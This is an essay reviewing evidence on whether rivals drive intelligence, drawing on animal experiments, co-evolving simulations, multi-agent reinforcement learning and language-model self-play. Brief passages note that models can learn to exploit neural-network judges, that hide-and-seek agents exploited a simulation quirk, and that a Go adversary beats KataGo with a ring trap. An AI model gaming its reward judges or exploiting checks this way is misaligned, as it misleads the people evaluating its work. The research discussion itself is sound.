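Other researchers have built models in which dealing with partners and enemies does favour intelligence. Muthukrishna and colleagues divide these models into four types by the source of the pressure for intelligence: cheating and cooperation, coordinating a large group, conflict between groups, and males competing for females.

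In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) modelled cheating and cooperation by evolving populations of 50 small neural networks for 50,000 generations. The networks played repeated games against each other. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift. Each driver would rather let the other dig, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. A network could gain up to ten units for computing and ten for memory, and each extra unit reduced its chance of reproducing. McNally and colleagues measured intelligence by the number of units.

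A network that always cooperates or always defects needs no units. But when cooperation began to spread, networks that could remember how an opponent had behaved did better, because they could cooperate with helpful partners and stop helping cheats. Selection for intelligence was strongest during these periods. Once nearly everyone cooperated, simple cooperators could do just as well without the fitness penalty of a memory. They spread, cheats that exploited them spread in turn, and the cycle could start again. In the snowdrift game, the spread of networks that responded to their opponents also strengthened selection for intelligence, which is the kind of arms race that the Machiavellian hypothesis describes.

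Cooperation makes brains smaller in one model and favours larger ones in the other because the agents faced different problems. In the brain model, a partner only contributes skill, whereas in McNally and colleagues' games a partner may cheat, so an agent has to work out whom to trust. Real animals probably face both situations. But the networks only played these games, so the results can't show whether dealing with cheats favours intelligence more than finding hidden food does.

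Gavrilets (2015), in *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, compared groups that struggle against nature with groups that fight each other. In both cases everyone in the group shares the reward, which tempts each member to let the others do the work. If n members each make an effort x, the group achieves

n^α × x,

where α is their ability to collaborate. Eight people with α = 1 achieve eight times as much as one person. If α is 0.2, they achieve only about one and a half times as much, because they keep getting in each other's way.

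A group's chance of success against nature depends on how its total effort compares with a fixed level of difficulty, while its chance in a conflict depends on how its effort compares with everyone else's. Pulling slightly harder on a rope tied to a heavy boulder achieves almost nothing, but in a tug-of-war between two weak teams it may decide the result. Conflict can therefore reward effort even when nobody is trying very hard yet.

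Better collaboration also has a cost in the model, because it takes more brainpower. Let s be the share of fitness that an individual loses for each unit of α above a starting level. In conflicts between groups, selection increases α if

s < ln(n) / (n − 1),

and α should settle near 1/s − (n − 1)/ln(n). For groups of eight, the limit is about 0.30. If s is 0.2, α rises to about 1.6, and eight people achieve roughly 30 times as much as one. If s is 0.4, collaboration doesn't improve. Against nature, collaboration improved only under much narrower conditions, chiefly when individuals were already good at it and the costs were low.

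Gavrilets concludes that our ancestors probably became good at working together by fighting other groups, then used the same ability against predators and to find food. On this account, competition between groups was important in human evolution, but it favored teamwork. Gavrilets says the model is about collaboration, not cognition in general.

### Taking competition away

Unlike comparisons and models, experiments can show what happens to real animals when a researcher removes competition. Hollis and Kawecki (2014), in *Male cognitive performance declines in the absence of sexual selection*, ran such an experiment on fruit flies. In three populations, they paired each female with one male at random, so males had no rivals and neither sex could choose a mate. In three others, they put five males and five females together in each vial. After about 100 generations, they tested the flies.

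The males from monogamous populations had become worse at finding a receptive female among unreceptive ones. When Hollis and Kawecki put a male with one receptive female and five that had already mated, males from both kinds of population courted about equally often. But after 20 minutes, 88% of the males from competitive populations were courting the receptive female, compared with 62% of the monogamous males. The typical monogamous male also took 19 minutes longer to mate. The two groups did not differ when the receptive female was the only one present, so the monogamous males hadn't simply become sluggish or unattractive.

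Males from monogamous populations had also become worse at learning something unrelated to mating. Hollis and Kawecki gave flies a mechanical shock together with one smell but not another, and an hour later let them choose between the two smells. These males scored 0.17 on average for avoiding the smell paired with the shock, compared with 0.42 for the other males. Females from monogamous populations learned as well as other females.

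The same decline appeared in all three monogamous populations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But besides rivals, the experiment removed mate choice and the problem of finding a receptive female among several unreceptive ones. A male without rivals could still face that problem, and might keep the ability to solve it. Hard tasks can therefore explain the result about as well as competition can.

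The females complicate matters. They had no more choice of mate than the males did, but afterwards 50 of them laid their eggs in the same bottle. Hollis and Kawecki suggest that learning may have helped females compete for food and places to lay, or that it may have used fewer of their resources. The males may have lost their ability because selection favoured brains that needed fewer resources, or because harmful mutations built up once learning mattered less. In either case, the experiment shows that competitive mating helped maintain an ability the flies already had, not that it created the ability.

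An experiment on seed beetles found a narrower benefit. Julian Baur and colleagues reported in 2019 that after 35 generations, males from populations with competition for mates were better at finding females than males from monogamous populations. But they didn't learn faster, and females from the competitive populations were no better at finding seeds to lay eggs on.

In streams without predators, wild killifish live at high densities, compete more with each other and have larger brains. Howell and Walsh (2022), in *Transplant experiments demonstrate that larger brains are favored in high competition environments*, moved fish from streams with predators to these crowded streams and recorded their growth and survival. According to the University of Texas at Arlington (UTA, 2022), Howell concluded that larger brains can increase fitness where there are many fish, few resources and intense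 competition. Because these conditions occurred together, the experiment can't show whether the fish needed larger brains to outwit each other or to find scarce food. Another transplant experiment, *Experimental transplants demonstrate shifts in predation favour evolution of aggressive behaviours*, found that the move also favoured aggression. Crowding may therefore select for larger brains and for aggression in the same fish, without either causing the other.

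### Was competition necessary?

People can breed cleverer animals without making them compete in intelligence. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) describes guppies that researchers bred for large or small brains. The large-brained lines did better on tests of cognitive ability, although the guppies didn't have to outwit each other to breed. This counts against the strong claim that intelligence can't increase without rivals. But the guppies inherited brains that had evolved among predators and competitors, and a somewhat cleverer guppy is still far from general intelligence. No known animal has an evolutionary history without rivals, so biology can't provide a clean counterexample to the strong claim.

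Biology offers even less evidence on whether rivals are the most efficient way to produce intelligence. Testing this would require comparing populations that face equally hard problems, some with rivals and some without. The fly and beetle experiments don't make that comparison, because removing the rivals also made the males' task easier.

Whether competition made animals intelligent depends on what competition means. Scarcity almost certainly helped, since food and mates were rarely unlimited, and even the brain model relies on it. Predators are rivals too, but their effect on brain size isn't consistent. *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases*, a study of guppies in Trinidad, notes that earlier surveys there had variously found larger brains, smaller brains and no difference where predation was heavier. Competition to outwit members of the same species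 is the least plausible general cause, because it fits some primates much better than it fits carnivores or cephalopods. It may still have mattered a great deal in our own ancestry. González-Forero's model gives it only a small role, but in Gavrilets's model conflict between groups is the most likely way for teamwork to begin.

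## Simulated agents trained with and without rivals

A programmer can run the same simulated world with and without rivals, changing nothing else. Such experiments give the clearest evidence of what rivals add, although the simulated agents are far simpler than any animal.

### Tests that evolve

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are the wrong way round. To sort three numbers, you can compare the first and second, then the second and third, then the first and second again. For 16 numbers, researchers published a network with 65 comparisons in 1962 and guessed that it was the shortest possible, but by 1969 others had found one with 60.

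Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried to evolve short networks of comparisons that sort 16 numbers. Each of 65,536 networks began with the same 32 comparisons, taken from the best known designs, followed by random ones. The program scored each network on a random sample of lists and let the better half reproduce. The best network had 65 comparisons. Progress stopped partly because the population settled on decent networks that no small change could improve. The tests also became too easy. After a few generations, almost every network passed almost all of them.

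Hillis then let the tests evolve as well. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 lists, and it scored a point for every list that the network beside it failed to sort. If many networks shared a weakness, the tests that exposed it multiplied, and those networks fared worse. The best network now had 61 comparisons, one more than the record.

A list of numbers can therefore act as a rival, because it succeeds when the network fails. But the two versions did not get equal resources. Each generation took less computation with evolving tests, so Hillis could run more generations. Hillis also tried varying the tests over time and across locations, but described only the evolving tests in detail because they gave the most interesting results. The experiment shows that evolving tests beat random ones, but not whether they beat other ways of choosing hard tests. The tests can also become too hard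 for the networks to learn from, and *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) reports results suggesting that milder parasites help here too.

### Digital parasites

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues came closer to isolating rivalry in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014). They used Avida, a simulated world of programs that copy themselves with occasional mistakes. A program gets the resources it needs for copying by performing one of nine logic functions. The hardest function, EQU, checks whether two binary digits are equal. Even the shortest way of doing this takes nearly 20 instructions that have to work together precisely, but EQU brought a program no more resources than the easiest function did.

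Zaman and colleagues added parasites to half of the runs. A parasite can infect a host only if both perform the same function, and it then takes 80% of the host's processing time. A host can escape by switching to a function the local parasites can't perform. Hosts shared a limited supply of resources in every run, so both halves had scarcity and selection, and only the parasites differed.

Every run started with a host that could perform only one of the simplest functions. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up much simpler than those that kept their parasites, though still more complex than hosts that had never had any.

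Two further versions of the experiment tested whether the parasites had to respond to the hosts to make them more complex. In one, the hosts faced a fixed mixture of parasites saved from the middle of an earlier run. In the other, the mixture changed over time exactly as it had in an earlier run, whatever the new hosts did. Both produced more complex hosts than no parasites at all, but less complex hosts than parasites that could adapt. In the second version, part of this gap may have arisen because the hosts wiped out their parasites in 30 runs, compared with 12 in the original experiment, and then had nothing to escape from.

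The parasites kept hosts from alternating forever between two easy functions. They became generalists, often able to perform four or five functions, so hosts were still vulnerable if they returned to a function they had given up. Zaman and colleagues also tried pitting one host against one parasite at a time, which removed the parasite population's memory of earlier functions. These hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites.

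These results are good evidence that rivals can drive complexity, but an earlier Avida experiment shows that complexity can also evolve without them. Richard Lenski and colleagues used no parasites and rewarded programs more for harder functions. EQU evolved in 23 of their 50 populations, compared with 17 in the runs with parasites, but the settings weren't identical, so the difference doesn't show that graded rewards worked better. Somebody who knows which easy functions lead towards a hard one can reward those functions and do without parasites, but the parasites had the advantage that nobody needed to design the graded rewards.

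### Programs that fight for a computer

In Core War, a game from 1984, two or more programs share a computer's memory and each tries to make the others crash. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write programs for this game and revise them over many generations.

They first evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. As a group, the evolved programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the human ones. But a single evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9% on average, because it had learned mainly to beat one opponent.

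They then ran a version in rounds. The winner of each round joined the list of opponents, and the next program had to do well against the whole list. The researchers ran this 96 times and tested the winners against 317 human-written programs that had not appeared in training. The share of these programs that a winner could beat or tie with rose over the rounds, and one program beat about 80% of them.

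Training against a growing list of opponents seems to produce broader skill than training against a single fixed one, but each new round also added more search and started from the earlier winners. A fairer test would use the same amount of search against a varied set of human-written opponents. The search also kept many different kinds of program alive, and it worked less well when Kumar and colleagues removed this feature. That result supports Lehman and Stanley's warning about contests that keep only the current best.

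As the arms race went on, the programs' behaviour changed less with each round. Programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, though their code stayed different. Competition in this game pushed programs towards one general strategy that was good for winning, rather than producing the endless new ideas that some supporters of competition hope for.

### From wrestling robots to hide-and-seek

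Most of the best-known results with competing agents don't directly compare agents trained with and without rivals. They became famous because the agents learned things nobody had asked for.

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated agents, some four-legged and some human-shaped, in four contests: a race to opposite goals, a blocking game, sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The winner got 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. The agents learned to duck, tackle and brace themselves. One sumo wrestler learned to step aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged, and a kicker moved quickly from side to side before shooting, to fool the goalkeeper.

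Competition taught these agents advanced skills, but they needed rewards designed by people to learn the basic ones. An agent that can't stand up will never score a penalty by accident, so it would have no success to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore gave points for standing and moving during roughly the first 10 to 15% of training, then phased them out. Agents that kept receiving these points throughout did worse. In sumo, they just learned to stand and move towards the centre of the ring.

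In the same year, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. The program uses these estimates to search possible continuations and choose a move. After each game against itself, it trains the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the final result. The improved estimates help the next search find better moves, which are then used to train the network further. AlphaZero became stronger than any human player, and its success is the main reason many researchers associate self-play with rapid progress.

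Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, wanted to see such progress in a world with physical objects. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a space with walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders got a point at each step when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers got the opposite. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare while the seekers couldn't move. Nobody rewarded the agents for touching an object, but they went through six phases:

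1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to get over the walls.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
5. After about 380 million games in total, seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter. A quirk of the simulation let them push themselves along while standing on a box and gripping it.
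6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building.

This is the kind of autocurriculum that Leibo and colleagues described. Hiders on the same team also cooperated, often by fetching separate boxes. In the last phase, teams of three locked 36% more boxes than a hider working alone.

But rivals alone were not enough. When Baker and colleagues varied the layout less from game to game, fewer phases appeared. The sequence also ended at the sixth phase, and they did not expect the agents to get further in that world, no matter how long they played.

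They also trained agents by curiosity, rewarding them for reaching situations that had rarely occurred before. A lone agent moved around and handled the boxes a lot when the reward depended only on the boxes' positions, but handled them much less when it also depended on their rotation and speed. Novelty search had similar trouble in the maze without outer walls.

Curiosity therefore worked well only after a person had decided which kinds of novelty were interesting, a decision that hide-and-seek didn't need. But the researchers judged the behaviour mainly by how much agents and boxes moved, a standard that suits a game about building with boxes. The gap between the two methods was much smaller on other tests of what the agents had learned.

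### Why even matches can lead nowhere

Even matches give a learning algorithm varied results, but the learner can still go round in circles, as rock-paper-scissors shows.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and an agent plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Against a copy of itself, it averages zero. But an agent that switches to paper beats rock 60% of the time and loses to scissors 20% of the time, for an average of

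0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

Training therefore shifts the agent towards paper. Once it plays paper 60% of the time, scissors earns 0.4, and once it favours scissors as heavily, rock does. After three changes the agent is back where it started. At every stage it breaks even against its copy, has varied results to learn from and has just found how to beat its previous habit, but it is still as easy to beat as it was at the beginning.

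One remedy is to choose the best reply to all past play instead of only the latest pattern. After one round of rock and one of paper, the best reply is paper again, because it beats rock and ties with paper. If the player keeps choosing this way, its record approaches equal shares of rock, paper and scissors, which nobody can exploit.

Training against older opponents also helps in richer games. Bansal and colleagues trained simulated human-shaped sumo wrestlers in four ways and had them wrestle one another. Those that had always trained against the latest opponent won 25% of their bouts on average, while those that had trained against opponents from the more recent half of training won 63%. Four-legged wrestlers did best when their opponents came from the whole training history. In Core War, Kumar and colleagues counted cycles in which program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These were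 77% rarer when each new program trained against up to ten earlier winners rather than only the last one.

### A champion that loses to a bad player

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a superhuman Go program losing to an opponent that an ordinary club player can beat. Many researchers had expected the problem to fade at high levels of skill, since a grandmaster doesn't usually lose to such a weak player.

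Their target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. They froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. Training the adversary took less than 14% as much computing as training KataGo, yet the adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, the adversary won 72% of the time.

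The adversary plays Go poorly, and amateurs beat it easily. It beats KataGo by luring the program into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe. KataGo would beat any of those amateurs in a normal game, so the three players form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Human experts have learned the trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several other superhuman programs.

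Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the weakness:

- **Practice positions.** KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The program then beat the old adversary, but a new version with a larger ring won 56% of games even when KataGo searched very deeply. Another adversary found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.
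- **A longer arms race.** The researchers alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. A newly trained adversary then won 81% of games against it at a moderate depth of search, after using less than 5% as much computing as the defender.
- **A different network.** They trained a Go program with another kind of neural network, in case the old design was to blame. It fell for ring attacks as well.

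Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. An agent and its copy have the same blind spots, so neither has an incentive to exploit them. The second defence is especially hard to reconcile with the view that rivals produce general skill. Although the defender's opponent kept finding new attacks, the defender learned to stop particular rings without learning the simple idea behind them, which people can teach to a beginner.

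### Did the skills leave the game?

A Go program that loses to an unusual style of play is failing at the game it was trained to play. The researchers who trained simulated bodies to compete also tested whether the resulting skills helped with different tasks.

Bansal and colleagues exposed a simulated agent trained in sumo wrestling to wind, which it had never encountered. In the weakest wind it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a maximum of 500, while an agent trained alone to walk lasted 179. In the strongest wind the averages were 123 and 95. The wrestler's skill did carry over, but sumo consists largely of staying upright while being pushed, which the walker had never practiced. An agent that trained alone against random shoves might have done as well as the wrestler.

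Baker and colleagues trained their hide-and-seek agents further on each of five new tasks that used the same boxes and ramps, and compared them with agents trained by curiosity and agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better at locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curious agents at remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall on each side.

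Most surprisingly, in the fifth test, agents that had built shelters throughout hide-and-seek learned to build one around a cylinder more slowly than agents with no experience, although they ended up equally good. Baker and colleagues suspect that the experienced agents' skills were so entangled that one could not easily be reused without the rest. They had also reset the last layer of each network before the tests, which may have erased some of the skill.

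AlphaZero offers even less evidence of transfer. Its method works for several games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and a network that has mastered Go can't play chess. In all these cases, competition produced impressive skill at the contest but only modest help with similar tasks, and none of the tests covered less similar ones.

### Training without an opponent to beat

Other researchers have tried to produce broader skills by varying the simulated environment. The POET algorithm of Wang, Lehman and colleagues generates obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground for a simulated two-legged walker. Each course has its own walker, and the algorithm regularly tests walkers on one another's courses and keeps whichever does better. A walker can lose its place to a better one, but walkers never obstruct one another.

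POET produced courses that its walkers could cross but that new walkers could not learn directly. New walkers also failed when the researchers trained them on a series of gradually harder courses leading to the same targets. The body and the target course were the same in each case, but POET's walkers had taken a detour through other courses, where they picked up abilities that later proved useful. Steadily rising difficulty was therefore not enough, and the walkers needed more varied courses rather than an opponent.

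In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) more directly compared ways of choosing tasks. They trained an agent to find its way through mazes and varied only how a program designed them. A random designer scattered blocks and rarely made anything that looked like a maze. A designer rewarded when the agent failed soon put the goal where no agent could reach it.

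Their own method, PAIRED, adds a second agent that is allied with the designer. Both agents attempt the same maze, and the designer's score is

the second agent's score − the first agent's score.

Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1. The designer gets nothing from an impossible maze, where both agents score 0, or from a trivial one, where both score 1. It gains only from a maze that its ally can solve and the first agent can't. As the first agent improves, such mazes have to become harder, but they remain solvable.

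Agents trained by PAIRED did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained by either of the other designers. Dennis and colleagues also proved that an ideal learner that minimises this gap in its worst case will choose a strategy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a strategy exists and that success and failure are clearly separated. A learner that tries only to improve its worst result has no such guarantee. If some mazes are impossible, its worst result is failure whatever it does, and getting better at the other mazes doesn't change that.

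PAIRED still involves competition, because the designer gains when the first agent does badly. But the agent learned poorly from the hostile designer, which could do anything to make it fail, and learned well only when the designer's reward depended on setting problems that some agent could solve.

DeepMind combined varied worlds with varied games in XLand, a simulated 3D space. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports that agents trained there could handle a wide range of tasks they had not seen, and failed completely on only a small percentage of the test tasks. Because the worlds, the goals and the other players all varied together, the result doesn't show how much the opponents contributed. AdA, a DeepMind agent from 2023, trained mainly on single-player tasks in an expanded version of XLand. It could work out unfamiliar tasks there by trial and error about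 as quickly as people, which suggests that opponents weren't essential for this kind of flexibility.

Self-play has a different problem in cooperative games. Once two copies of an agent find a convention that works, they have no reason to try another, whereas in a zero-sum game each copy has a reason to exploit the other's habits. Researchers often study this with Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen and prepare soup together. For example, agents that have learned to always walk clockwise round the kitchen get stuck when a new partner walks the other way.

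The usual remedy is to train an agent with many different partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained each agent with only a copy of itself and varied the kitchen layout. Their program could generate about 10¹⁷ layouts. They trained every method for three billion steps, then paired the agents with unfamiliar partners.

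In the five standard kitchens, agents trained in varied kitchens worked better with new partners than agents trained with varied partners, even though only the second group had practised there. In 100 new kitchens, the agents trained with varied partners in one kitchen scored zero. They had learned particular sequences of moves, while the agents trained in varied kitchens had learned something closer to how to share a kitchen.

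Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The agents trained in varied kitchens scored higher than those trained with a pool of different partners, but lower than agents trained in the same kitchen with a specialised method. People still rated the agents from varied kitchens as the best partners, and these agents bumped into people least often. Extra practice in one kitchen made them better there and worse in new ones.

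This result is strong evidence for the value of varied tasks, since learning in many environments taught agents to deal with many partners. But it compares two kinds of cooperative training, so it isn't direct evidence about opponents. Jha and colleagues note that, in competitive games, earlier work found that focusing on only the opponents or only the environment can be a mistake. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses the two together, because an opponent that is easy to beat in an open field may be very hard to beat in a maze.

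## Language models: capability without rivals, and what self-play adds

Each simulated agent became good at one game or one kind of world. A single language model can solve an equation, fix a program and explain a rental contract, so language models are a better test of whether a general learner needs rivals. The two main methods of training them don't involve an opponent.

### Learning from text and from correct answers

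During pretraining, a model goes through an enormous amount of text and predicts, at each point, which token comes next. It gives every possible token a probability, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's settings so that the token that did come next becomes more likely. If the model gave that token a probability of p, its error is

−ln p,

which is zero for a correct prediction made with certainty, about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

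A language model's prediction error depends only on the model and the text. The text doesn't get harder as the model improves, and it makes no difference how well another model predicts the same sentence. Most writers aren't trying to be hard to predict, as someone choosing a password is; a recipe writer, for example, wants the reader to follow the recipe. Text is hard to predict for other reasons. Being able to do the physics helps a model predict the last line of a worked physics problem, and keeping track of what a character in a farce doesn't know helps it predict what they will say on opening the wardrobe.

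After pretraining, developers can improve a model's reasoning by rewarding correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually pure case, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a pretrained model no examples of good reasoning to copy. The model answered questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. A rule compared its final answers to mathematics problems with the right ones, and a computer ran its code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for writing its reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as a judge because models can learn to exploit such judges.

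The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. When it attempted each problem several times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to recheck its steps, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It also did well on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

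### Do the answers compete with each other?

R1-Zero's training did include a comparison that looks like a contest. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm gave each answer a score of

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If 12 had been right, each would have scored only about 0.6. An answer therefore scores less when the others do well, and the 16 scores always add up to zero.

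Even so, the answers can't interfere with each other. The model writes each one without seeing the rest, and a right answer stays right however many others there are, so there is selection without rivalry. Students graded against each other may become rivals by hiding library books from their classmates. A model's answers would become rivals only if they could interfere in a similar way, for instance if they were programs running on one computer and could slow each other down.

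As in two-player games, comparing answers teaches the model most when some are right and others wrong, so the questions should be neither too easy nor too hard. DeepSeek used existing questions with known answers, so its method leaves open where new ones will come from.

As of late 2026, the strongest models can solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for years. But the leading laboratories don't publish their full training recipes, so outsiders can't tell how much of this ability came from self-play. R1-Zero is weaker but more informative, because DeepSeek explained how it trained the model. It is a serious counterexample to the claim that every generally intelligent learner needs rivals. Anyone who replies that R1-Zero wasn't generally intelligent would have to say which missing ability a rival would have supplied.

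### Did the model inherit the results of competition?

Supporters of competition can also reply that people wrote the training text and competition helped to shape people, so perhaps the model inherited the results of competition rather than avoiding it.

This is probably true of the data, but a learner can use what people wrote without facing rivals itself. Accepting the objection therefore means giving up the claim that each learner must face rivals. Language models can't refute the weaker claim that competition must occur somewhere in the history of any general intelligence, because all their training text comes from people with the same evolutionary past. Animals can't refute it either, for a similar reason.

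The objection also applies to more than competition. The writers' ancestors searched for water, cared for infants and lived through droughts, and human writing reflects all of that too. To find out whether competition was essential, researchers would need text from minds that evolved without it. They could run a more modest test by removing trials, wars, debates and sport from the training text and seeing which abilities suffered. This would measure how much models gain from reading about rivals, but not how much competition contributed to the evolution of the writers' minds.

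The objection is strongest as a limit on what can be credited to exact scoring. A network with random settings would almost never produce a right answer to a competition problem, so it would have no success to learn from, like Bansal and colleagues' untrained footballers. Pretraining on human text gets a language model past this stage. The text may also pass on ambition and scheming, as Drexler acknowledges, so a model that never had a rival could still have learned how rivals behave.

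The objection also applies to self-play, because language models trained this way normally start from human text too. But an experiment can start several copies from the same pretrained model and give only some of them an opponent. All the copies then inherit the same things from human text, so any difference between them comes from the later training.

### Practice at three small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by having each one play both sides of three text games: noughts and crosses; Kuhn poker, in which two players each get one card from a pack of three and can bet or fold; and a game in which players trade resources that they value differently. A win earned 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

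Because one side often has an advantage, the algorithm compared each result with the average for that side. If the first player in noughts and crosses averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win, which scores 1, counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and just gave moves, and its scores on other tests fell.

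With the correction, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model from Alibaba, improved from 34.0% to 44.5% on average across eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, although it had practised only the games. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7%.

Training against an opponent that kept improving worked better than training against a fixed one. When the model trained against a fixed version of Google's Gemini, its win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found ways to exploit Gemini. When it trained against itself, it continued to win about half its games and its reasoning kept improving. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random.

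However, Liu and colleagues didn't compare their main results with the same amount of reward training on problems without an opponent. They do cite ViGaL, which improved a single agent's mathematics by training it on visual and spatial games. Their own results suggest that the games partly brought out skills the model already had. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, and a game with three cards can't have taught the model much mathematics. Models with more previous training also gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, improved by 2.0 points, and a model that had already trained on reasoning problems improved by 1.4.

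### Comparing games with other problems

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made some of the missing comparisons. They had a language model invent and program new two-player zero-sum games. A second model then programmed each game from the same description, and the researchers discarded any game whose two versions ever produced different results. Including SPIRAL's three games, they had 29 families of games and 336 variants.

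They trained their models in two stages. First, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played the games against itself, and the smaller model learned to copy its reasoning and moves. The smaller model then played against itself for reward. This table gives average scores on 13 reasoning tests:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | GLM-4-9B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45.5 | 53.5 | 54.3 | 43.1 |
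| Copying moves without reasoning | 28.8 | 13.3 | 17.7 | 8.4 |
| Copying reasoning on non-game problems | 60.8 | 67.2 | 61.8 | 53.7 |
| Copying play in SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 68.4 | 62.7 | 42.7 |
| Copying play in GameSmith's games | 62.5 | 70.3 | 65.1 | 47.9 |
| Copying, then self-play, in GameSmith's games | 64.9 | 73.1 | 65.4 | 48.8 |

Copying a stronger model's reasoning in games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 45.5 to 62.5, a gain of 17 points. In a control, copying the same amount of text from the same teacher's reasoning on non-game problems added 15.3 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, whether or not it was about a game. The smaller model also had no opponent at this stage, since it was learning from records of games another model had played. Learning the moves or the answer format can't explain the gain, because the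 version trained without the reasoning did much worse than the untrained model.

Copying the games still worked better than copying the other problems for three of the four models. This is impressive because the other problems came from eight collections with known answers, 43% of them were competition mathematics, and Li and colleagues kept only solutions that reached the right answer. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.7 on the mathematics tests after copying the games and 40.6 after copying the other problems. Li and colleagues think the new betting and trading games gave it practice in arithmetic. For Mistral-Nemo, the other problems worked better by 5.8 points.

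A greater variety of games also helped. When Li and colleagues kept the number of recorded games the same but took them from 23 families instead of four, the average rose from 59.1 to 63.5. With all 29 families, more than about 1,000 recordings made almost no difference. One would expect this if a model learns mainly from the range of its tasks.

Self-play after copying added 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and between 0.3 and 2.8 for the other models. With the same games and starting model, self-play added only 0.2 points when it used SPIRAL's method of judging whether a result was better than expected. Since the opponent was the same, much of the benefit depended on how well the algorithm used the results. A fairer test of rivalry would replace the second stage with equally varied single-player puzzles, also scored exactly. Until someone runs it, the 2.4 points could come from having an opponent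 or from more practice.

### Skills that help only in the game

A model can win a game with knowledge that is useless elsewhere. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *STRATAGEM* that a poker player may win by remembering that a king beats a queen, or by listing the possible cases and calculating the average payoff of each choice. Of the two, only listing cases also helps in mathematics, but a reward for winning reinforces both equally.

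Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL's method on Qwen3-4B-Base using its official code. The average score on the same eight tests rose by about 4.4 points, less than half the original gain, and the score on one set of competition problems fell from 50% to 45%.

Their own method, Stratagem, has GPT-4 rate the model's reasoning in a sample of the games. Training then uses

(result − expected result) × φ + 0.2 × ψ,

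where φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how general the reasoning is, and ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it develops during the game. If a model wins by relying entirely on facts about the cards, φ is near zero and the win teaches it little.

With this method, the average rose by about 10.3 points. Some of the individual gains rest on very few problems. The score on the 2024 AIME doubled from 10% to 20%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gain is three more right answers. Stratagem also loses one of the main attractions of games, a score that persuasion can't change, because a model might learn to write reasoning that GPT-4 rates highly but that is no better.

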